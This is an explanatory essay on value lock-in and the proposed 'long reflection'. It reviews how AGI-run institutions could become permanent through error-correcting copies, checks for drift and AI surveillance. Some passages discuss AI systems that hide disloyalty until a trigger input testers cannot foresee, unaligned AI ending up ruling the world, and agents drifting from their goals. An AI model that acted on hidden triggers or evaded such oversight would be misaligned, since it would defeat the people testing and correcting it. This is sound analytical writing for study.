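# Lock-in windows and whether humanity can commit to reflecting before they close

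## What lock-in is and what it means to reflect before it

In writing about humanity's long-term future, lock-in is an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the world. The feature may be the values of powerful people, the constitution of a planet, or the ownership of other star systems. Extinction is the clearest example, because it settles almost every question about the human future. Most of the argument, though, concerns events that civilization survives but that determine its course, perhaps for millions of years.

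The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that humanity spend a very long time working out what is worth aiming for before it takes steps that could lock in its future. MacAskill thinks those steps may come soon. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he estimates that the variance in the future's value (roughly, the spread between how well and how badly it might go) will shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of that shrinkage to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. Much of his case rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

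### Three definitions

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". He describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could include a world without humans, one where civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, or one where civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

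Defining lock-in as the impossibility of change is close to what most people would mean by the word, but it raises the question of who is unable to make the change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) points out that the answer is often unclear when some of the actors were built to dislike certain changes. For example, a government might be run by AI officials who have full power to amend the constitution but were designed to be averse to doing so. Whether change is impossible there depends on whether the officials count as having the option. MacAskill objects, relatedly, that a definition based on impossibility leaves out a ruling group that could change society at any time but never will, which he considers one of the central cases of lock-in.

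An obvious way to repair a definition that requires change to be impossible is to require only that things stay the same. Holden Karnofsky does roughly this in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, where lock-in means that key facts about society, such as who is in power or which ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He contrasts it with "dynamism", in which such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. MacAskill objects that what counts as lock-in then depends on how strictly one reads "stay in place". A loose reading includes features that nobody would call locked in, while a strict one excludes a society that swings between boom and bust forever with no way out of the cycle. He also thinks that some turning points matter a great deal without fixing any feature of society in place. For example, if either the United States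 or China became the dominant world power after superintelligent AI arrived, its form of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but which country had become dominant could still make a lasting difference.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature as locking in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. They measure uncertainty from the perspective of an imagined, very well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as chance. A good forecast in a newspaper therefore doesn't lock anything in, even if it makes readers much less uncertain, and a feature can lock in without any of them noticing.

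They admit a weakness in their definition, which covers both a ruler who rashly fixes his current best guess about the ideal society and a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument but is unlikely to change its mind because it has already reflected a great deal. Anyone who wants to recommend reflection needs to tell these two apart, but the probabilities may be identical in both cases.

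MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and regards lock-in as little more than a large amount of it. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, if it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifespan, and if it predictably changes what one should think about the value of civilization even in the very distant future. He framed these conditions to answer the objection that the effects of anything people do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually fade away.

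The condition about value is awkward for anyone who wants to reflect first, because it requires judging today that an event makes the future better or worse in expectation, and the usual reason for reflecting is that today's moral judgements are unreliable. They can still think an event bad because it removes a choice that better-informed people would have made better than chance. But someone who doubts that reflection improves choices could accept that an event closes off most possible futures and still deny that it meets MacAskill's test.

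### Four constitutions

Suppose that the world will eventually live under one of four constitutions, A, B, C or D, and that each has a 25% chance. In information theory, entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse. Four equal chances give 2 bits, the amount of information in two tosses of a fair coin. Now suppose that an alliance that favours A wins a war, and the chances become 85% for A and 5% for each of the others. The entropy falls to 0.85 × 0.234 + 3 × 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.85 bits, so this one event has removed more than half of the uncertainty.

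The table adds some intermediate cases. Its last column gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy as each case.

| Chances of A, B, C, D | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equal options |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 85 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.24 | 1.2 |

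None of these numbers marks the point where lock-in begins. Even the 85% case is arguable under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, since it leaves only one of the four possibilities if a 5% chance counts as trivial, and all four otherwise. MacAskill accepts this and says that no bright line separates lock-in from other path-dependence, because there is none for "notable" uncertainty or a "significant" reduction in it.

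Entropy also doesn't measure how good the constitutions are. If A has a value of 100, B and C 50 each, and D 0, the expected value before the war is 50. If the war raises A's probability to 85%, the expected value rises to 90; if it raises D's to 85% instead, the expected value falls to 10. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases. If all four constitutions were equally good, the war would shift the probabilities just as much, but it would not meet MacAskill's condition about value.

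A world that has settled on constitution A can also keep changing. A may allow elections, new parties, scientific research and amendments to most of its own articles, so that life under it looks different every decade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe institutions that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They also count it as lock-in if many independent groups set off to settle space in different directions and coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible. This fixes no institution, and each settlement may keep changing rapidly, but the groups can no longer make a common decision.

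### Values, institutions and resources

Values, institutions or the ownership of resources may lock in, and one can do so without the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about values. They define global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors could previously have ended up with many different values, but now all hold values from a much narrower range that none of them is likely to leave. Lock-in need not be permanent to meet their definition. They would include one that ended after a billion years because civilization from Earth met aliens, provided that it had substantially affected how valuable the future is.

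An institution can outlast its founders' beliefs, particularly if AI systems run it and enforce its rules. A distribution of resources can outlast both, because if star systems are easy to defend, whoever first occupies them may keep them indefinitely, even if their religion, government and everything else about them change. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular person or regime, and he counts values that specify how they should be revised.

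A world dictator shows how the kinds of lock-in interact. When he takes power, he has locked in very little about values, because he might later reflect at length or hand power back. MacAskill grants this but still regards the takeover as a clear case of persistent path-dependence. Dictators often want to keep their power, and nobody around a dictator can make him defend his moral views against opposing arguments.

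Lock-in can also be good. A ban on slavery that lasted as long as civilization would satisfy every definition above, and few people would count it as a loss. *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as another example, and adds that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from locking in later. But slavery is also the standard example of why lock-in is dangerous. MacAskill often points out that Aristotle was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. If his generation had been able to make its values permanent, it might have done so believing it was right.

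So it isn't enough that a rule seems obviously right to the people who adopt it. A ban on slavery also keeps more options open than it closes, because slavery takes away people's choices and any part they might play in later moral argument. Ord reasons similarly in notes to his book. He considers the principle that we should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in, then suggests a gentler approach of requiring a delay or a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others, so that a later generation could still make them, but slowly and deliberately.

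### When the window closes

A lock-in window is the time during which an important long-run outcome is still open and deliberate choice can still change it. The window can close before the outcome is settled. For example, a roulette ball is still rolling when the croupier stops taking bets, but gamblers can do nothing about the result.

Reflection takes time, and acting on its results takes more. Suppose a world convention will choose among the four constitutions thirty years from now, careful study needs twenty-five years, and persuading the delegates needs another ten. The study then had to begin at least five years ago to leave enough time for both. Five years ago, each constitution still had a 25% chance of being chosen, so an observer watching the probabilities would have seen no sign that the window was closing.

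A lock-in window may also close gradually, with no clear date. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a dominant group that first makes itself stable enough to last a few decades, then uses those decades to secure a few centuries, growing more certain of its values over time. There might be no sharp point at which those values lock in, but the result could be just as permanent. MacAskill calls a related process, in which a short hold on power makes a longer one possible, "lock-in escape velocity", and concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, worries less about careful thinkers who reach a bad conclusion after years of study than about events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, after which compassionate people never get control (quoted in MichaelA, 2020,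 *Quotes about the long reflection*). He suspects that most of the suffering to expect in the future would come from such events.

### The proposal to reflect first

MacAskill set out the proposal for a "long reflection" in a January 2018 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduces it with the case of Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who also ranked the races by moral worth. If people as thoughtful as Kant and Aristotle erred so badly, people now alive are probably making errors of similar size, and a civilization that spreads through space would carry its errors with it. Under the proposal, humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then hold off on settling the stars or building any one kind of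 civilization while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years studying what is of value. The proposal also had political appeal, because people who disagree about where civilization should end up might still all support a period in which to find out.

MacAskill returned to the subject that September in another podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. He separated three problems that are often grouped under AI alignment: getting an AI system to do what its user wants, getting AI to serve what society as a whole wants, and working out what people ought to want. A few hundred years ago, he remarked, "society" would have meant white men, and an AI that served society's wishes would have served theirs. He proposed the long reflection as a way to address the third problem. According to the transcript that MichaelA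 quotes, he called it reckless to tell a highly capable AI to find out what is right and then do it, even though he has some sympathy for the view that moral truths exist. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments while humans keep the decision, at least for a long time.

The Global Priorities Institute, an academic centre at Oxford, took up the idea in a research agenda by Hilary Greaves and co-authors, announced in February 2019 in *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*. The agenda described a long period in which civilization, perhaps with improved cognitive abilities, "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value". It left open whether humanity's situation warrants such a period and how to implement one.

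Ord's 2020 book made the long reflection the second of three steps. Humanity should first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, and then work to achieve its potential. His figures, which *What is existential security* reproduces, show why security has to come first. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, the same 10,000 years that MacAskill wanted for thinking, and the chance of surviving that long without a catastrophe would be about 37%. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90%.

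Ord's version is also less of a standstill than MacAskill's first sketch. Life and progress in most areas would continue, and Ord suggests keeping in mind the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields. Humanity could act before it finished reflecting, as long as it was confident enough in the broad shape of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step. It would therefore have to hold back from only a fairly small set of actions, though someone would have to decide which ones.

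Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Greaves and co-authors), thousands or millions of years (the writer Wei Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in the September 2018 interview). MacAskill reasons from proportion, as one might when deciding how much thought to give to a choice of career. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested at least 0.1% of the whole future, which would be a million years if the future lasts a billion. None of the four figures is an estimate of how long moral philosophy takes. MichaelA expects that people should, or at least will, spend less than 10,000 years on the reflection. The entry also records an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin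 Hanson that making humanity safe would require many of the irreversible decisions the reflection is supposed to precede.

MacAskill has since widened the idea in *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), which defines a viatopia as an intermediate state from which society is already heading towards a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one proposal for such a state. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. Viatopia is an alternative to both utopianism and what Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. Utopians choose a perfect society and aim for it, but later generations have found most past utopias appalling. Protopians deal with the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives little help in choosing between problems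 when superintelligent AI brings many huge ones at once.

His provisional list of what a viatopia might contain includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, and collective deliberation in which better arguments tend to win. It also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and making the arrangement hard to overturn. These last two conflict, because a society that wants to keep its options open has to rule out closing them, at least for a while, and to that extent it has already locked something in.

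### Promises to wait

Sanjay, commenting on MichaelA's post, asked how anyone would stop people from taking far-reaching steps on their own while the rest of humanity deliberated. He supposed a totalitarian world government could do it, but assumed that nobody intended one. MichaelA replied that he didn't think anyone had a detailed answer, and hoped that a civilization that had managed to make itself safe would have found some of the answer in the process.

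Sanjay's question is about commitment. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it later would be impossible or unattractive. For example, a landlord who holds a deposit can rely on the tenant's wish to get the money back rather than on the tenant's character. A promise to postpone settling space or building some AI system has to restrain governments and companies that may gain a great deal by going first, and it has to keep restraining them after the people who made it have left office or died.

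Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility, which they call speculative, that AGI could help humanity commit to reflecting before lock-in. Parties that disagree about values could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it. AGI might then help prevent the premature lock-in that it also threatens to cause. But an unbreakable treaty is dangerous if it contains a mistake. Ord, who sees the tension between binding humanity to safety and minimising lock-in, leans towards commitments that resemble constitutions, which are very difficult to overturn but can still be changed. Such a commitment would have to restrain those who would gain by moving early while leaving the eventual choice open, and whether humanity can make one before the windows close remains an open question.

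## How values and institutions could be made to last

No government has come close to lasting a million years, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI would make it feasible for an institution to last that long. They begin with the reasons past states have fallen. If technology could remove those reasons, the instability of past regimes would be weak evidence about future ones.

### Why regimes have ended

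Many states fell to outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War, and the Aztec empire was about a century old when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign states to invade it or prompt it to change.

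Totalitarian regimes can also change when their rulers die. In a chapter on the risk of a stable totalitarian world, which he quoted on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao's. He considers succession the key to how long such regimes last. Future leaders need contact with the outside world for the country to keep up with its rivals, but that contact weakens their faith in the system. Caplan therefore fears any technology that would solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government.

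Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks ageing matters less than Caplan does. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia, and Sandberg's reasons for disagreeing. Sandberg used databases of political leaders to model how age changes their chance of losing power. Dictators ruled for about 12 years on average, and in his model they would have ruled for about 4 years more without ageing. New dictators are at high risk of losing power because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they get rid of their rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But few die at home in bed, and most lose power to members of their own circle.

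Sandberg's analysis was still unpublished when *AGI and Lock-in* cited it in 2023. An average is also a poor guide to lock-in, which might need only one exceptional ruler. If one dictator in 250 gained a thousand years and the rest gained nothing, the average would also rise by four years. His data come from rulers who depended on ambitious human subordinates, who were a greater danger to them than aging. An immortal dictator with loyal AI officials would avoid both dangers.

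Dictators are already getting older. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo found that their average age rose from 55 to 65 after 1950, while that of democratic leaders stayed at around 55. The explanations he considers include better medicine and better strategies for staying in power.

New technology has changed values too. Farming brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. *AGI and Lock-in* gives two reasons why technology might stop changing values. Civilization might eventually invent everything important, a point known as technological maturity. Well before then, one coalition might become so dominant that no invention would let a weaker group with different values overtake it.

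The remaining threat is revolt from within. Some coups succeed because the army or the security forces launch them or stand aside, and a regime could prevent these by replacing its soldiers and police with loyal AI systems. Other rebellions succeed despite resistance from the regime's supporters, but these become implausible if the regime is far more powerful than its population.

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky adds that past governments could monitor little of what went on in their societies, and that droughts and other natural events upset their plans. Many modern governments also don't want to keep things as they are, because voters expect them to improve people's lives. He thinks this motive for change could weaken too, if technology advanced so far that there was little left to improve.

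### Storing values in a mind

If a group wanted its constitution to last for millions of years, a written text would preserve the words but not everything the group meant by them. The Bible, for example, has influenced people for many centuries, but nobody can ask its writers about moral problems that new technologies have created. With AGI, the founders could leave behind a mind that later officials could question. It might be an emulation (a detailed software copy of a human brain) or a new AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

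Emulations of people could be hard to control because people have partly selfish goals and their values drift for many reasons. Two copies of the same person, for example, could come into conflict if each cared about its own happiness. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control. They think it could preserve a wide range of values, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule that future decisions must be democratic, but not values that themselves count lock-in as bad.

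The institution would then store copies of this mind in many places. If an earthquake destroyed one data centre, the others could supply a replacement. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy every copy.

### Correcting errors

Small hardware faults could still corrupt the copies or their computations. The simplest protection is to give the same task to several copies and accept the majority's answer.

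Suppose each copy errs 1% of the time, the errors are independent, and every question has a yes-or-no answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong if at least two err. The chance that exactly two err is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three err is 0.01³, for a total of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must err, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

| Copies | Smallest wrong majority | Chance of a wrong majority | Wrong answers expected per million |
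|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.03% | 298 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, which is why long computations remain practical. A computation with *w* steps has *w* chances to go wrong, so one with a thousand times as many steps needs each step to be about a thousand times more reliable. That takes only about four more copies. In general, the hardware needed per step grows in proportion to log *w*, so the total number of operations grows in proportion to *w* log *w* instead of *w*. A trillion-step computation, for example, needs about twice as much redundancy per step as a million-step one.

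Storing information reliably takes even fewer resources. Information theory shows that, under certain assumptions, long messages can be stored with an arbitrarily small chance of error, using extra space equal to a small constant multiple of their length. These methods work on discrete numbers, such as ones and zeros, which almost all AI systems already use. They also require errors to be independent. If a meteor hit a computer, it would damage all the bits at once, so redundancy inside that computer wouldn't help, though copies elsewhere would survive.

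Keeping the copies far apart doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake. Suppose the founders want to preserve democracy, but their AI has learned that democracy means holding elections on schedule. If a later government bans every opposition party but still holds elections on schedule, all five copies will approve. Adding more copies wouldn't change this, and error correction would preserve the misunderstanding along with everything else.

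Even a small shared flaw can matter more than all the independent errors. If a tenth of each copy's 1% error rate came from a flaw they all shared, a panel of five would err about 0.1% of the time, roughly a hundred times the figure in the table. Adding copies would hardly reduce that rate.

### Checking for drift

A perfectly preserved mind may still change once it starts to work, because it has to learn about the world it is judging. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate component, learning might not change them. But humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions, habits and patterns of thought, and if AGI does the same, new experiences might change its values.

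Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to solve this by consulting the original mind again. When an important question comes up, the institution would start several fresh copies of the stored mind and tell them only what they need to know to judge it. Each copy would hear the evidence and arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, or on anything else the copies agreed should be irrelevant, the institution would have reason to suspect drift. It could also show a fresh copy a faithful summary of what a better-informed copy had concluded, and ask whether the better-informed copy had broken a rule that should never be broken.

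But it isn't always clear whether a mind has drifted or has responded sensibly to new information. According to the paper, the answer depends on the original goal. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes for moral progress. An Aristotle restored in this way might conclude that a successor who had come to oppose slavery had drifted.

AI systems that do everyday work would need checks as well. The institution could often return them to a thoroughly tested state, and have supervisors approve their work without seeing everything the systems had seen. It could also test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. However, testers could not stage every situation that might trigger disloyal behavior. For example, a disloyal system could behave well until it saw the prime factors of some enormous number, which it could easily check but its testers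 could not find. The institution might then have to rely on supervising the system when it received an unprecedented input, or on understanding its internal workings well enough to see what it intended to do.

A sufficiently cautious institution could also avoid whatever threatened its stability. If an argument repeatedly made its AI systems disagree, the institution could settle for a mediocre but safe decision and keep the systems away from that argument in future. It could stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values, or even stop technological progress, so that it rarely faced a new kind of question. That would make stability easier to maintain, but a civilization that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

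### Holding off rivals

The institution would also have to survive attempts to overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes here that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then use loyal AI systems for all essential work, so that strikes or desertions by humans could not bring it down. Its opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution would have the resources to watch for that.

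In the most extreme version, one AI system would watch each person all the time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, which together probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost about $88,000. They also report that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000. Their estimate covers hardware and assumes that the necessary AI already exists.

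They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space beyond its control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a highly centralized world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a more divided one would survive.

Natural disasters are probably a small threat to long-lasting institutions. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills the plants that people depend on. AI systems with nuclear power or stored energy could do without sunlight for several years.

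### Long lives, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill describes other ways for values to last, some of which need no central institution. The simplest is for the people who hold them to stay alive. In his Forethought essay, he imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. According to Sandberg, subordinates bring down most dictators. Replacing them with copies would remove that threat, provided that the copies didn't turn on one another. Even someone who cares nothing about what happens after their death has a selfish reason to hold on to power if they expect to live indefinitely.

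Even people who die could choose the values of those who replace them. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems and that their designers will choose their preferences. He thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without much surveillance or force, because the population would sincerely support him.

Values could become permanent even in a free society if people designed their successors to share them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on each generation being somewhat free of the previous one's opinions. Well-meaning parents could remove that freedom by ensuring that their children agreed with them.

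People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious believer could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind, or a party member could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove how deep it was. MacAskill worries that ordinary people might face social pressure to lock in whatever views their community considered decent. Some of these changes would also be self-sustaining. For example, someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no wish to undo the choice.

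Values might stabilize even if no one tried very hard to preserve them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this plausible if technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, AI could reliably serve any goal, and no set of values gave its holders much of an advantage over others. They argue that stability is possible with surveillance, testing and a dominant institution, but do not claim that all three are necessary.

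### From feasible to likely

The authors are confident that information can be preserved and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less certain that AI systems can acquire the right goals and keep them. They know of no specific credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have excluded every source of drift.

They are most confident about the stability of a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. A civilization that lasted for trillions of years would have to travel through space, and it might encounter physical events that nobody has foreseen, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a stable society could last a trillion years. They claim more firmly that the arguments justify a probability of at least 20%.

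Both figures are about what a civilization could do if it tried. The authors say much less about whether anyone will try, and allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. Even so, they think some lasting stabilization is likely over very long periods. If a society has a 0.1% chance per century of entering a state it can never leave, the chance that it will have done so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 1,000 centuries, and more than 99% after 5,000. Avoiding this would require reliable protections against lock-in, which are themselves a kind of stability.

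There are also ordinary reasons to want stability. Libertarians might want permanent protections for individual freedom, and almost everyone might want to ban a weapon that could destroy civilization. Even people who want to leave all the big decisions to later generations might want to guarantee those generations good conditions for deliberating. If AGI made society very rich, such guarantees might cost only a small part of its wealth. And if AGI made wars and changes of power happen much faster, people in government might want a far more stable world just to live out their natural lives.

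### Competition and continued change

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age as people do, but it changes all the time and consistently decays. Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since many immortal beings could go on competing with one another.

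*AGI and Lock-in*, published a year after Hanson's review, answers part of it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't rely on immortality alone. Their institution could bring back its founders every day and ask whether they approve of what it has become, which a city can't do. Hanson also thinks there are good reasons to doubt that AI systems will keep their values in a separate component, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for the possibility that they won't. Hanson's examples do show that long-lived things change by default, so preventing change would take deliberate effort.

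Hanson's point about takeover is harder to answer. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how a dominant institution could survive, but assumes its dominance. Hanson thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that might produce it, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and Hanson has long been sceptical of such scenarios. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. But lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, need not be permanent.

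Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his own case that this may be the most important century. In Cold Takes he admits that his discussion of it was thin and relied on informal notes by Riedel, and that he is far from confident about it. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, but not competition between societies. Advanced governments could still attack one another, and threats would affect how they negotiated even if they never fought.

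He sees some ways military competition could end. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space could turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If none of these happened, competition might continue for billions of years.

But continued competition might not keep the future open. Karnofsky suggests it could fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings, who might do little except strive for resources. Hanson also thinks competition may eventually make the fittest values the most common. That outcome could reduce uncertainty about the long-run future as much as a permanent dictatorship would, without any ruler choosing it. Karnofsky contrasts it with a truly dynamic world, which people might have to protect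 by deliberately preserving diversity and preventing both dictatorship and unrestrained competition.

Hanson worries more about the central organizations that would protect a long reflection. He expects values to converge much faster if these organizations have the power to regulate competition, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks the danger of giving them that power. A body that could prevent major changes during a long reflection might also be able to lock in its own values.

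### The problem of alignment

Every version of the AGI-run institution depends on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that a solution is achievable with enough time and effort, because developers could test AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone can test people and might learn to read the systems' thoughts. But they don't predict that developers will take the time. They also point out that if companies kept building more capable systems without a solution, AI systems with unintended goals might end up ruling the world, so failure to solve the problem might not leave the future open and under human control.

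The plan also uses AI systems to check one another, and that could make matters worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models alignment as a race between forces that maintain it and forces that wear it away. In simplified form, with τ for the level of alignment, the equation is

dτ/dt = base alignment − η × Δm.

Base alignment includes spending on safety, human values present in public data, and expert corrections. Δm is the gap left by work that humans can't check or that costs more to check than it is worth, and η is the rate at which that gap causes drift. When AI systems verify one another using synthetic data, η rises. This is an economic model, not a measurement of any actual system, so it can't show that a carefully designed institution would fail. But it implies that such an institution would need checkers that don't share the faults they are looking for.

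Researchers have begun to measure drift in real systems. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) describes how language-model agents move away from their objectives during tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps. It distinguishes two failures. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the information the agent uses in later steps, so the agent might need a reminder. In binding drift, the goal and the things it concerns are both present, but the agent loses the connection between them and might apply the right instruction to the wrong thing.

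An institution that relies on a stored original could consult it to restore a missing goal, but that would not by itself ensure that an agent applied the goal correctly. The same work criticizes evaluations that accept an agent's own report that it has finished, and a single overall score for drift that can't show which failure occurred. Losing track of a task is different from coming to value something else. These agents' failures show that stability doesn't come automatically, but the agents are an early technology that nobody designed to last for centuries, so the failures don't set a limit on what later systems could achieve.

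### If reflection leads to agreement

Even if institutions were perfectly stable, the future might not depend on who built them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the possibility that all institutions that take philosophy seriously would eventually behave in much the same way. This might happen if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. It might also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal that agents have reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do, even if they can never communicate.

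If reflection leads to agreement, the claim that a wide variety of values could be made to last would be false for institutions that kept reflecting, but still true for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions. A libertarian founder and a religious one might start with very different constitutions, but their successors would reach similar conclusions if both were free to follow the arguments. Even an incoherent set of values could survive for millions of years if its guardians prevented anyone from discovering the incoherence. The choice of founders would therefore matter less than whether they left their successors free to reflect.

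## How the time for choosing could run out

If advanced AI makes very durable institutions possible, the time left for reflection depends on how soon somebody builds one and whether ordinary events could also settle the future without anyone intending it.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose that every year the world has a 1% chance of entering a state it can never leave. The chance of avoiding that state for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the risk over the century is about 63%. The cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years. To keep the total risk below 10% over a reflection lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to stay under about 1 in 95,000.

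The real risk is unlikely to be the same every year. Suppose it is 5% a year for one turbulent decade and 0.1% a year afterwards. The risk over the century is then about 45%, with 40 percentage points of that in the first ten years. People who planned a fifty-year study around the century's average risk would still be collecting evidence after the turbulent decade had ended.

### Lock-in escape velocity

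In his Forethought essay, MacAskill illustrates lock-in escape velocity with a new world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to make another 20 in power very likely, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

Whether the process can go on forever depends on the chance of losing power at each stage. If that chance is 20% every time, the leaders keep power through *n* stages with probability 0.8ⁿ, which tends to zero. If it starts at 20% and halves at each stage, their chance of keeping power is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which tends to about 65%. The table compares these two cases with a constant risk of 1% a year.

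| Stages completed | Years in power | 1% risk every year | 20% risk every stage | 20% risk, halving every stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 74% | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 70 | 49% | 51% | 68% |
| 5 | 310 | 4% | 33% | 66% |
| 10 | 10,230 | almost 0 | 11% | 65% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | almost 0 | 1% | 65% |

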